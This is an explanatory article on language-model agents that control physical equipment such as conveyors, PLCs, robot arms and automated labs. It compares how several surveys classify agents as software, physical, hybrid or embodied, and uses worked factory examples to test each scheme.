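# Software, physical and hybrid LLM-powered agents, and the problem of uncertain output in physical environments

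## What is an LLM-powered agent, and how does it act on the physical world?

An LLM-powered agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, interprets a situation and chooses actions that tools or machines carry out. Many agents do only digital work, such as answering e-mail, editing files or querying a database. Others control conveyors, robot arms and production lines. Surveys often use this distinction to classify agents as software, physical or hybrid. Factories are a good test case for agents that act on the physical world because computers already control the machines there, and a wrong command can break equipment or hurt someone.

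### Tokens and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model generates paragraphs, program code and commands to machines in the same way.

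The temperature, written $T$, sets how strongly the sampling step favours the likelier tokens. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the wider the gaps between the scores. Suppose a model is writing a command for a conveyor and has reached the word for the direction. At $T = 1$, it assigns a probability of 70% to "forward", 20% to "backward" and 10% to "stop" (the figures are invented).

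| Temperature | "forward" | "backward" | "stop" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 39% |

At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most probable token every time. The conveyor command then always reads "forward", which is wrong every time if the belt should run backward. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a Stuttgart doctoral thesis on models that run production equipment, Xia (2026) similarly argues that a temperature of 0 makes the output more uniform, but that a decision based only on an unexplained estimate of probability remains unreliable.

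### From model to agent

A model by itself takes in text, images or sound and outputs text, so it cannot start a motor. Liang and Tong (2025), in *LLM-Powered AI Agent Systems and Their Applications in Industry*, treat the model as one component and use "agent" for the whole system that perceives its surroundings, decides and acts. The rest of the system is mostly ordinary software. In Xia's design, for instance, one program fills a fixed template with the agent's role, the task and the current state of the equipment, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. A second program converts the reply into a strict format that other software can execute.

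*Embodied AI Agents*, a survey from Meta (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), excludes from its definition of embodied AI agents robots that people steer remotely and robots that only follow pre-programmed instructions. Most existing factory machinery falls outside this definition because, although it is automatic and often very reliable, its designers specified in advance what it does under each condition they foresaw.

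An agent works in a loop of observing, planning, acting, and observing again. In Liang and Tong's account, the agent receives a task and gathers context for it from databases, search engines or other agents. The model then generates a structured response, and software checks it against format and safety rules before anything executes. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal.

It is easy to build a system that looks like an agent but lacks the second observation. Xia and colleagues did so in their first prototype, which they published in 2023 and ran on a modular production system in their laboratory. The model received descriptions of the machines and wrote a whole sequence of production steps at once. It received no live operating data and no feedback on the effects of its commands, so it could plan for a new order but could not respond when something changed partway through. The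 successor keeps a log of time-stamped events and gives the model the newest entries before each decision, so the model can take the effects of its earlier commands into account.

### Sensors, actuators and controllers

A command reaches a moving part through equipment much older than language models. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, describes this equipment as a control loop with three kinds of device. A sensor measures some physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or switch, applies the correction to the process.

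A conveyor belt is set to run at 0.20 metres per second. When a sensor on the roller measures 0.18, the controller raises the power to the motor, and a moment later the sensor measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the output feeds back into the next correction. In open-loop control, the machine follows its settings without this feedback.

Control loops also nest, with one loop supplying the set point for another. NIST gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and the language model usually belongs near the slow end. It may send a command to run the belt forward for thirteen seconds, while faster controllers below it hold the speed.

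### The PLC and its scan cycle

In a factory the controller is very often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged industrial computer that car plants adopted from around 1970 in place of cabinets of hard-wired relays. A PLC runs one program over and over. Each pass is a scan, and it has a fixed order:

1. The PLC reads all its inputs and stores a copy of them.
2. It runs the program once, from that copy.
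3. It writes all the outputs to the actuators.

*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which describes a tool that checks PLC programs mathematically, gives a typical scan time of 1 to 100 milliseconds. The PLC's stored copy of the sensor readings does not change during a scan, so if a part reaches a sensor just after the copy is taken, the program will not register the part until the next scan.

Engineers write many PLC programs in Structured Text, which resembles the teaching language Pascal. In the current edition of the international standard for PLC languages, IEC (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission, specifies it as the textual language, next to graphical ones in which the engineer draws the logic as a ladder or as connected blocks. A program to push a part off a conveyor might contain these lines:

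```
IF PartAtExit AND StationFree THEN
    Pusher := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

When the sensor at the exit detects a part and the station has room, the pusher extends. The fragment is valid Structured Text and would compile inside a complete program, but it never sets `Pusher` back to `FALSE`. Unless another line does so, the pusher stays out and blocks the next part.

That fault depends on memory. *Trace2ST* (2026), a study of how to reconstruct PLC programs from recorded signals, stresses that a PLC carries timers, counters and other stored values from one scan to the next. The same sensor readings can therefore produce different outputs at different moments, so a single scan isn't enough to judge a program. According to *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), which tests PLC programs written by language models, a fair test has to fix the starting state, the sequence of inputs, the passage of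 time and the scans to be examined. With all of those fixed, the PLC gives the same result each time, while a language model that samples its output may not.

### Three routes from model to machine

Suppose an agent is told to take the part at the end of the conveyor to the inspection station. It observes that the exit sensor detects a part and that the station is free. It plans a transfer, acts, and then observes again to check whether the part has arrived. Three designs share this loop but differ in what the model outputs when the agent acts.

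**The model writes a control program in advance.** Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built an assistant that does this at a Fraunhofer institute in Lemgo, Germany. Their demonstration plant puts chrome, red and black metal discs on a conveyor belt and sorts them into boxes. The engineer first supplies the list of the plant's inputs and outputs, its labels and its existing programs, then asks in plain language for a sequence, such as two red discs, one with an insert, followed by a chrome one. The model writes the program in Structured Text. Before the plant can run it, the engineer has to start the compiler and separately confirm that the code should go to the PLC.

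For the part on the conveyor, the model would write the code that reads the exit sensor and starts the transfer, perhaps days before the part exists. Once the engineer has loaded the program, the PLC runs it on every scan without the language model and treats every part the same way. A mistake in the code would also repeat, but engineers have time to look for it before the program runs.

Kersting and Benndorf found that signal names alone did not give the model enough information, so they also had to explain where the magazines stand, which way the belt runs and the order of the actuators. They show the approach working on one plant but have not yet carried out a measured comparison. The assistant itself checks only that the code compiles.

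**The model calls ready-made functions while the process runs.** Engineers write a named function for each thing a machine can do, and the model chooses which ones to call. The transport robot in Xia's laboratory has four: "move dock", "load", "unload" and "undock". To have the robot carry a part from one module to another, the model makes five calls in a row, so that the robot docks at the first module, loads the part, undocks, docks at the second module and unloads.

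The later version of the system makes such choices one at a time. Software translates raw PLC signals into short sentences for the event log. In one excerpt, a sensor detects a workpiece at the start of a conveyor at 12:05:00, and at 12:05:01 the agent calls `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)`, which runs the belt for thirteen seconds. One second is quick for a language model, but a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan completes a hundred scans in that time, so the fast work stays with the PLC.

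The list of functions limits the damage, since the model can only call movements that someone has programmed. It can still choose the wrong function or the wrong number of seconds, and it chooses again for each part. Xia and colleagues tested several models on 100 recorded situations and compared the answers with the correct commands. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, got 81 right without extra training. It made no mistakes in the routine situations, for which the prompt contained written procedures, but it answered only 41% of the unexpected ones correctly. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap matters because a PLC can already follow written procedures, and the reason for adding a language model is to handle unexpected situations.

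**A vision-language-action model, or VLA, outputs a robot's movements directly.** Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind system. Its builders took a model that already handled images and text and trained it further on recordings of robots at work, until it could output robot actions as well as words. In Kadam and Parsa's general scheme, a VLA receives camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint positions, and produces a "chunk", a short ordered list of the robot's next movements.

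Some VLAs express movements as tokens. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes a method that divides the continuous range of each movement into small intervals and assigns a token to each. "Two millimetres to the left" then has its own token, which the model predicts as it would predict a word. Other VLAs use a separate component to generate a smooth trajectory directly.

For this task, a robot arm beside the conveyor would receive the camera picture and the sentence "put the part in the inspection tray". The model would output a stream of small displacements and a signal to close the gripper, without calling a predefined function such as "load". This makes a VLA attractive where parts lie at odd angles, but it also means that there is no list of permitted actions to inspect beforehand.

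RT-2 computes actions one to three times a second and OpenVLA, a widely used open model, about six, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. Computing movements in chunks makes up for this difference. The model π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a single desktop graphics card, and the robot can then carry out up to 50 movements a second. However, the robot works from an old image while it carries out a chunk. If it executes 25 movements at that rate, half a second passes before a new image has any effect, and a part on a moving belt will have shifted by then. Even a VLA does not drive the motors directly. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a study of how to predict failures in such robots, notes that a low-level control system still converts the model's actions into joint movements.

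*Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for robots in general between hierarchical systems, which keep planning and execution in separate modules, and end-to-end systems, which go from perception to action in one model. Builders also combine the two. Kadam and Parsa describe Hi Robot, in which one model turns an open-ended request into short spoken-style subtasks and π0 carries them out. Similarly, for the part on the conveyor, a factory could have a language model call the function "load" and a VLA inside that function work out the grasp. The function would keep its name and its place on the list, but what it does would vary from call to call.

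## How does the division into software, physical and hybrid agents work?

Liang and Tong's survey, a conference paper from May 2025, classifies agents by their "mode of interaction with the environment", which in their view determines where an agent can operate and what it can do. An agent that answers e-mail and one that runs a conveyor can use the same language model, but they belong to different classes because they act on different things. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) instead ranks industry agents on five levels of capability, from systems that carry out instructions to systems that set their own goals.

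### The three types

Software-based agents work entirely in digital surroundings. They act through databases, internet access, simulations and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Physical agents perceive their surroundings through sensors such as cameras, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they act through motors, wheels or robot arms. Liang and Tong call the third type "adaptive and hybrid". These agents combine the abilities of the other two, learn continuously from both digital and physical interactions, and adjust their decisions over time.

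| Type | Environment | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Software-based | Sandbox | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek; automated financial trading |
| Physical | Sensor-based | Smart manufacturing |
| Adaptive and hybrid | Real-world integration | Traffic management, healthcare assistants, predictive maintenance, supply chains |

The survey lists these applications with references but doesn't show in detail why any of them belongs in its class, and some of the references fit badly. For physical agents it cites only *LLM-Enhanced Human-Machine Interaction for Adaptive Decision-Making in Dynamic Manufacturing Process Environments* (Keskin, Joosten and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that lets factory staff query and chart production data. For traffic management it cites *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Optimize the Routing of Vehicles* (Dikshit, Atiq and colleagues, 2023),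 which describes routing with traffic forecasts, genetic algorithms and other machine learning methods rather than language models. The examples therefore give the classes little support, so the classes have to depend on their definitions.

### One architecture for all three types

Liang and Tong describe a single architecture with five parts:

1. The language model interprets the task and plans.
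2. Tools let it call APIs, databases and other models.
3. Memory usually takes the form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.
4. Sensing brings in text, images, speech or readings from devices.
5. Guardrails filter what goes into the model and what comes out.

They name "Multi-Context Prompting (MCP)" as the technique for the tools. This seems to be a slip, since the works they cite there concern the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The difference matters because a prompting technique only changes what the model reads, while a connection to a tool can let it take actions.

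Together, the parts carry out the same loop as the conveyor agent. Liang and Tong name five stages in this loop: task input, context augmentation, decision and planning, output guardrail, and action execution. In the conveyor example, the output guardrail might reject a running time of thirteen hours.

Action execution may mean interacting with software, triggering an automation script or instructing a robot. The steps before it can be the same for a chatbot and a factory agent. An agent's type therefore depends on what its builders connect to it, and can change within hours if someone adds a tool that controls a pump.

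### A sandbox with internet access

In computer security, NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines the term as a tightly controlled environment for running untrusted applications, usually without access to the file system or the network. Liang and Tong use the same word for the environment of software-based agents, but they include internet access among the ways those agents act.

Financial trading shows why the label "sandbox" is misleading. The trading agents in the survey did well in backtesting, where researchers ran them on past market data. That is a sandbox in the ordinary sense, since no order reaches an exchange. If someone gives the same agent a live brokerage account, its orders spend real money that restarting the program will not recover. The agent is still software-based but no longer contained. "Sandbox" in this classification can therefore only mean that the agent has no body,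 and a designer who took it to mean that the agent is safe would leave out protections it needs.

### Two definitions of "hybrid"

The definition of the hybrid class includes both a mix of digital and physical interaction and continuous learning, though an agent can have one of these properties without the other.

| | Does not learn from experience | Learns from experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital only** | A chatbot that answers from a fixed set of documents | A trading agent that revises its strategy after losses |
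| **Digital and physical** | An agent that reads orders from a database and runs a conveyor | The same agent, if it also revises its procedures after failed transfers |

Only the agent at the bottom right meets the whole definition. The one at the bottom left doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, although it is probably the most common design in factory research. Xia's later system is at or near the bottom left, because it uses an event log to react to what has just happened but does not improve from week to week. The five-part architecture doesn't show where this design belongs either. None of its parts retrains the model, and although memory could store lessons from earlier runs, Liang and Tong describe it as a source of outside knowledge.

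Without the learning requirement, any agent that combines software and physical abilities would count as a hybrid, which makes the class too large. Any agent built on the five-part architecture has tools and memory, so it already does digital work, and adding a robot arm would make it a hybrid. Hardly any agents would still count as physical. The closest would be a vision-language-action model that turns camera images directly into movements and never looks anything up.

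Healthcare assistants raise a different problem, because Liang and Tong count them as hybrids although they may not move anything. One of their examples, *MDAgents* (2024), judges how complex a question from a medical dataset is, then recruits suitable AI agents to analyse it and settle on an answer. Another example, Polaris, holds spoken conversations with patients. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a main model that leads the conversation while specialist models supply it with information such as doses and laboratory results. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which can also book appointments, transfer calls and send text messages, all of which are digital actions.

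Polaris takes in sound, and Liang and Tong list microphones among the sensors of physical agents, so a defender of the classification could argue that Polaris senses the physical world. By that standard, a chatbot with a voice mode is also a hybrid. Hearing a measurement also differs from making one. If a patient reads out a blood pressure, the figure comes from the patient's own device and passes through a telephone line and a speech recogniser before it reaches the model. Mukherjee and colleagues list a swapped digit in a vital sign as a typical cause of errors that look like bad reasoning.

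It would be clearer to leave learning out of the definition and to ask about sensing and acting separately. A predictive maintenance system, which estimates when a machine will need repair, may read vibration sensors but only send warnings. If it is wrong, a technician makes a needless visit or a bearing fails without warning. Both mistakes are costly, but the system cannot start the machine by mistake, whereas an agent that controls the motor can.

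### Starting a machine through a network call

Some agents set machines running remotely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected its GPT-5 model to a laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which clients operate remotely through software. OpenAI wanted to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a mixture of cell components, without living cells.

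In the laboratory that Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, GPT-5 writes a file specifying what goes into each of the 384 small wells on a plastic plate. A validation program checks that the laboratory can handle the layout, control samples and volumes. Other software translates the file into instructions for the robots, which dispense the liquids, incubate the plate and measure how brightly the test protein glows. GPT-5 receives the results in another file and designs the next batch. People mostly prepare the materials and load and unload them. Smith and colleagues report that the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds, while OpenAI's article puts the figure above 36,000. The best mixture produced the test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work.

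This system fits both the software and hybrid classes. GPT-5 exchanges only files with the laboratory, which fits Liang and Tong's description of software-based agents as influencing the world through APIs and other digital means. It also seems to be a hybrid, because robots dispense liquids in response to those files and measurements of the result shape the next decision.

The first reading is too broad, because if sending a digital message were enough to make an agent software-based, no agent with a language model at its centre would be physical. Every command from a language model starts as a digital message. The agent in Xia's laboratory, for example, produces only a line of text, `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)`, and other software does the rest. It can hardly matter whether the message travels two metres or two thousand kilometres.

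Liang and Tong's own distinction between a model and an agent gives a better answer. GPT-5 is the model, and the agent is the whole system, including the laboratory instruments and robots that sense and act. The system is therefore a hybrid agent, at least if one sets aside the requirement of continuous learning. NIST defines operational technology in a similar way. Its definition covers both devices that interact with the physical environment and systems that manage those devices, so it includes software that acts on the environment only through the devices it manages.

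Two drives on Mars are harder to classify. NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, on routes that an AI model had planned from orbital images and ground-slope data, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model was Claude, which Liang and Tong list among their software-based examples, and it also wrote the commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. However, before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.

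The two cases differ in whether the agent's output can have a physical effect before a person next makes a decision. In the laboratory, a file that passes the automatic check can go on to the robots, and the staff's main job is to keep them supplied. For the rover, engineers examined the commands and then chose to send them. Claude's own actions in the rover task changed only digital things, so it worked as a software-based agent, and a team of people put its plan to physical use. Without this rule, almost any agent that sends e-mail could be classed as physical, since almost any e-mail can lead someone to move something. The rule works less well when a person approves every command without reading it. Such an agent still counts as software-based, but the machine is almost as exposed to its errors as it would be with nobody there.

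### What the division is good for

Although their boundaries are loose, the classes help a designer see what kind of work an agent will require. For a software-based agent, the designer mainly has to decide which data it may read, which accounts it may use and how to undo a bad change. Sensors add noise, gaps and delays to the agent's information. An agent with actuators also needs limits on movement, a safe way to stop and a way to check that the intended effect took place. NIST has a separate security guide for operational technology, partly because such equipment has its own requirements for performance, reliability and safety.

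The protein experiments show a kind of problem that designers of hybrid agents should expect. In the first round, wells on the same plate with identical recipes gave results whose standard deviation was more than 40% of the average. Checking the files could not have revealed the problem, because they were valid and the robots could execute them. Smith and colleagues found part of the cause in the liquids. Some stock solutions formed solid particles, and others were too concentrated for the dispenser to deliver accurately. They changed the solutions and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

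Timing requirements follow the classes less closely. Polaris moves nothing physical, yet it has to answer almost at once because a long silence spoils a telephone call. Mukherjee and colleagues report a median of about 0.4 seconds before its main model begins to respond, against 2 to 22 seconds for the leading general models in their comparison. GPT-5 worked with plates that incubate for about 20 hours, so a few more minutes of computation made no difference. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the Mars rover, however fast the model is. A designer has to base the deadline on the process itself. The class does indicate what happens when the agent misses that deadline. A caller may tolerate a pause, but a part on a moving belt will no longer be where the agent expected it.

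### The difficulties that the survey names

In their survey, Liang and Tong discuss four challenges. The first is latency, the delay before a model responds. Large models are slow and expensive because they need a lot of computation. Liang and Tong mention industrial monitoring as one of the tasks that suffer from the delay, but the survey gives no response times for agents that control equipment.

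Another challenge is the lack of common tests. Most benchmarks for language models measure the quality of an answer, but an agent also plans, uses other systems and adapts to changes. Liang and Tong therefore call for measures such as the rate of completed tasks, and for simulated environments that test different agents under the same conditions. On the conveyor, this would mean counting the parts that reach the inspection station, because a command can be well formed even if the part never arrives.

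On security and privacy, they describe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to mislead the model. They also warn of leaks of personal data and of attacks that reconstruct training data from a model's answers. They list unauthorised actions among the consequences and critical infrastructure among the industries at risk, but they do not trace how an attack would reach a machine.

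The survey discusses the remaining challenge, output uncertainty, in general terms. Liang and Tong use the phrase for responses that are inaccurate, biased or invented, and attribute the problem to the vast and varied data used to train models. Their high-stakes examples are legal documents, medical diagnosis and "autonomous systems", and they discuss moving equipment no more specifically than that. They recommend filters, voting among several models, checks against outside sources and human approval. They also write that critical settings need both accuracy and consistency, but do not examine the two separately, although a model at temperature 0 can be consistent but inaccurate. As a survey, the paper reports no experiments on physical agents, so it cannot show how often such agents make errors or what the consequences are.

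Integration, the work of connecting an agent to existing equipment and software, is not on the list. It comes up as an obstacle in financial trading, in a remark that uncertain output makes agents hard to use in critical settings, and in the conclusion, as a hope for agents that fit smoothly into industrial systems. The architecture covers it only with the phrase "instructing robotic systems." Before a model could run one small production line, Xia had to write functions for each machine, as well as software that turned PLC signals into sentences. Ginkgo's laboratory was already fully automated and built for control by software, but the team still needed a validation program and custom code to transfer files in both directions. Smith and colleagues say "a key technical hurdle" is getting a model to produce designs that the available equipment can physically carry out.

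## How do other surveys classify agents by embodiment?

Many surveys classify AI agents by embodiment, meaning whether an agent has a body and what kind, but they differ on what counts as a body. Some count only machines that sense and move, while others include an animated face on a screen or a pair of glasses someone wears. Others instead classify agents by what happens to their output or by their purpose. The same factory system can therefore be classified as embodied in one survey and digital in another.

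### Definitions from before language models

To separate software agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. The definition includes a thermostat, as a very simple robot whose whole environment is a temperature, but excludes a program that calculates one month's wages and stops, because its output has no effect on its next input. Since the definition covers both software and machines, Franklin and Graesser then sorted the agents that met it into "natural kinds", much as biologists sort organisms.

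German automation engineers also defined agents without reference to a body. The 2010 edition of their guideline VDI/VDE 2653, which Vogel Heuser (2016) quotes in slides, calls a technical agent "an encapsulated (hardware/software) entity with specified objectives". Under this definition, both a scheduling program and a conveyor with its controller can be agents. DIN Media's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018), the publisher's page for the guideline, lists the May 2018 edition as current. In a preview of the guideline, VDI, the engineers' association behind it, says that there is still no standard concept of an agent and that industrial automation hardly uses agents.

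### Classifying by the body

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model agents for manufacturing, distinguishes two forms of agent. Software-based agents work through databases, APIs and engineering programs. Embodied agents have a physical carrier, such as a robot, a vehicle or an intelligent machine tool, and turn plans into movements in real time. Liang and Tong would put an agent with both abilities in a third, hybrid class, but Ren and colleagues instead describe two agents that cooperate. For example, a software-based scheduler might decide that a part should go to inspection, and a transport robot would take it there.

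This classification works less well when one agent does both software and physical work. In their chapter on applications, Ren and colleagues describe manufacturing agents as "a combination of software and hardware", which fits neither category. They also call research and development agents software-based, but their examples include Coscientist and ChemCrow, which design chemical experiments and physically carry them out.

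*6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (Dai, Xiang and Yang, 2026) also uses two classes but defines the embodied one more strictly. An embodied agent must have a real physical carrier, which rules out simulated robots and digital twins, and it must do more than repeat a fixed program. The paper's prototype lets a person control an industrial robot arm remotely through a device that transmits touch. Fung and colleagues at Meta would not count such an arm as an AI agent, because their definition excludes remotely steered robots.

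Fung and colleagues, on the other hand, count an agent as embodied even if its body exists only on a screen. They distinguish virtual, wearable and robotic agents, and exclude only web agents with no visual form. They say one purpose of a body is to make people trust an agent and interact with it more easily, which an animated avatar can do. Their virtual class even includes androids with artificial skin and motors that move the face. They consider smart glasses embodied "from the user's perspective", since the agent shares the wearer's view and the wearer carries out the physical actions.

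In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) classifies agents by where they mainly interact: with text and tools, in the physical world, or in a simulated environment. Xu counts both robots and smart devices as embodied, so an agent that controls a building's heating would presumably qualify.

### Five levels of capability

Ren and colleagues add a second dimension, which runs from simple assistance to agents that improve themselves.

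| Level | What the agent can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, calculates values and runs tools on explicit instruction | Set the goals, choose the main steps and make the final decisions |
| 2. Task execution | Completes well-defined tasks within preset limits | Step in when something unexpected happens |
| 3. Scenario expertise | Handles a whole problem, such as diagnosing a complex machine, and adjusts its plan to feedback | Confirm safety-critical operations and other decisions with serious consequences |
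| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several processes, machines and information systems | Supervise major failures, high-risk operations and anything outside the agent's authority |
| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge, strategies and skills from long experience | Set safety limits, and validate and govern the changes |

In this scheme, learning from experience is a separate level, so an agent that runs machines but does not learn belongs at a lower level. Such an agent had no clear place in Liang and Tong's scheme.

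The levels do not measure danger. A robot arm that packs one product could be at Level 2 and still crush a hand, while the worst output of a Level 4 scheduler that coordinates several production lines may be a bad timetable. In the review's descriptions, human confirmation of safety-critical operations first appears at Level 3. At Level 2 the main protection is the narrow scope of the task, which helps little if the task involves a heavy arm near people.

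### Classifying by the path to a physical effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want to help regulators decide how much oversight an agent needs. They divide environments into three kinds. In a simulated environment, such as a game, it is often possible to reset everything. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output, make a decision or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent affects tangible objects directly, and some changes may be permanent.

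They combine the environment with the agent's causal impact, meaning how much it can change there, to give a rating for "efficacy" from 0 to 5. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For all others, the values in their matrix amount to a sum:

$$E = c + e$$

Here $c$ is 1 for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive, while $e$ is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for a mediated one and 2 for a physical one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores 1. ChatGPT-3.5, which can influence people only through its answers, scores 2, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4.

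A single score makes very different agents comparable, but it hides whether an agent acts on real equipment, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know. An agent with complete control of a simulated factory scores $3 + 0 = 3$, and an agent with a few functions for a real conveyor scores $1 + 2 = 3$, but only the second can injure anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the ratings as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine them. For a factory, reporting the two parts of the sum separately would already help.

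*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes digital from physical agents by their immediate action space, roughly the set of things they can change directly. A digital agent changes information, for instance by editing a file or calling a software service. It remains digital even if another system turns that change into movement. A physical agent changes positions, forces or the condition of objects.

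The monograph also describes "system-level" physical agents, such as a smart factory or an automated laboratory, whose sensors, machines and computers are spread over a site rather than housed in a single body. Such an installation counts as an agent if it has a goal, has authority over the necessary equipment, and adjusts its actions based on measured results. A collection of sensors does not qualify because it cannot intervene. A production line that runs a fixed sequence while a human operator makes all the adjustments does not qualify either.

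### Classifying by purpose

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by the kind of state they try to change. Digital agents try to change digital states, and embodied agents try to change physical or simulated physical ones. The third class, "combodied" agents (from "companion" and "body"), tries to change a person's state over time.

Their example is an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A software agent can send another reminder, and a robot can bring the pills. Neither action reveals whether the person forgot, had side effects or refused. A combodied agent would keep a record of the person's situation, which the person could correct, and use it to decide what help, if any, is appropriate. It might then act through software, a robot or a human carer.

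The channel through which an agent acts therefore does not determine its class. A watch that measures a pulse is not necessarily combodied, and neither is a chatbot that remembers a name. The classes also overlap, and Ding and colleagues place autonomous laboratories at the intersection of the digital and embodied classes.

### Five factory systems compared

Five systems show where the classifications differ. A maintenance chatbot answers technicians' questions from manuals. A production scheduler changes the order of jobs in the software that releases work to the shop floor. An agent calls machine functions over a network, such as `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)`, without human approval. Smart glasses capture a worker's view and give spoken instructions for an assembly. A VLA moves a robot arm. The surveys do not discuss exactly these systems, so the entries apply the surveys' definitions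 to them.

| System | Ren and colleagues | Fung and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | *Physical AI* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance chatbot | Software-based | Not embodied | Mediated | Digital | Digital |
| Production scheduler | Software-based | Not embodied | Mediated if people start the jobs | Digital | Digital or embodied |
| Agent that calls machine functions | Unclear | Unclear | Physical | Digital alone, physical with the equipment | Embodied |
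| Smart glasses | Unclear | Wearable | Mediated | Digital | Embodied or combodied |
| Robot arm run by a VLA | Embodied | Robotic | Physical | Physical | Embodied |

The surveys agree on how to classify the arm and mostly agree on the chatbot. However, if the manufacturer gave the chatbot an animated face, Fung and colleagues would classify it as a virtual embodied agent, even though its answers would be the same and it would still not be connected to a machine.

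In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's classification, the scheduler's environment depends on what happens after it changes the job list. The environment is mediated if a supervisor reads the list and starts each job, but "physical" fits better if the machines fetch the next job automatically. Ren and colleagues assign production scheduling to software-based agents in either case. Ding and colleagues' classification depends on how the agent's success is measured. A valid schedule is a digital product, but the agent's target is physical if the company judges it by finished parts.

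The surveys differ most on smart glasses. Fung and colleagues call them embodied because they have a camera and are used in the middle of physical work. The glasses meet only half of Ren and colleagues' description of an embodied agent, because they sense the workplace but have no actuators. *Physical AI* classifies software that only recommends an action as digital. Under Ding and colleagues' scheme, glasses used to assemble a product have a physical target, while glasses that follow a worker for months to build up skill are closer to the combodied class.

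These differences follow from what each group wants to study. Fung and colleagues study what an agent can perceive and how people relate to it, so the camera and the wearer are central. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel study how an agent's output reaches the world, and the glasses' output reaches it only if the worker acts.

### The agent that calls machine functions

The agent that runs the conveyor is the hardest to classify because its own action is digital, but the belt responds without a person in between. Fung and colleagues' scheme gives no clear answer, since the agent has no visual form and a conveyor may not count as a robot. Ren and colleagues list APIs among the tools of software-based agents, but they also include "cyber-physical devices" among the carriers of embodied agents.

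Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions place the conveyor agent more firmly in a physical environment. It is plainly not in a simulation, and it has no human intermediaries, which a mediated environment requires. They also expect an agent in a physical environment to act "through its own mechanisms", and the conveyor belongs to the factory. That could be an objection to this classification, but if the agent can start the belt whenever it chooses, a person standing beside the belt faces the same risk whoever owns it.

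Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this case when they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, with tools attached. They give it a 3 and describe it as acting mainly in a mediated environment, but able to shape the world "more directly" through API calls. The awkward wording points to a gap between their three environments. An agent that trades on a live exchange without approval does not fit the scheme, because it is not in a simulation, handles no tangible objects and needs no human intermediary. Yet they mention such agents as an example of high impact.

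*Physical AI* classifies a call to a software service as a digital action. This seems to conflict with its general definition of physical AI, which counts "commands to controlled equipment" as physical intervention. Whether the program that starts the conveyor is digital or physical depends, as with GPT-5's protein laboratory, on whether the equipment counts as part of the agent. The program alone is digital, but it forms a physical agent together with the conveyor, its controller and the exit sensor if the system has the authority to start the belt and uses the sensor reading to decide what to do next.

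In the monograph, the agent's boundary depends on the task. In a chemistry laboratory, a mobile robot can move a vial by itself, but a search for a better catalyst also needs the instruments and the software that selects the experiments.

The wider boundary is the right one for a risk assessment, because an engineer who examines only the program will see that it sends short text messages but miss the danger to someone with a hand on the belt. The wider boundary is also consistent with the German guideline, in which hardware and software can form one agent.

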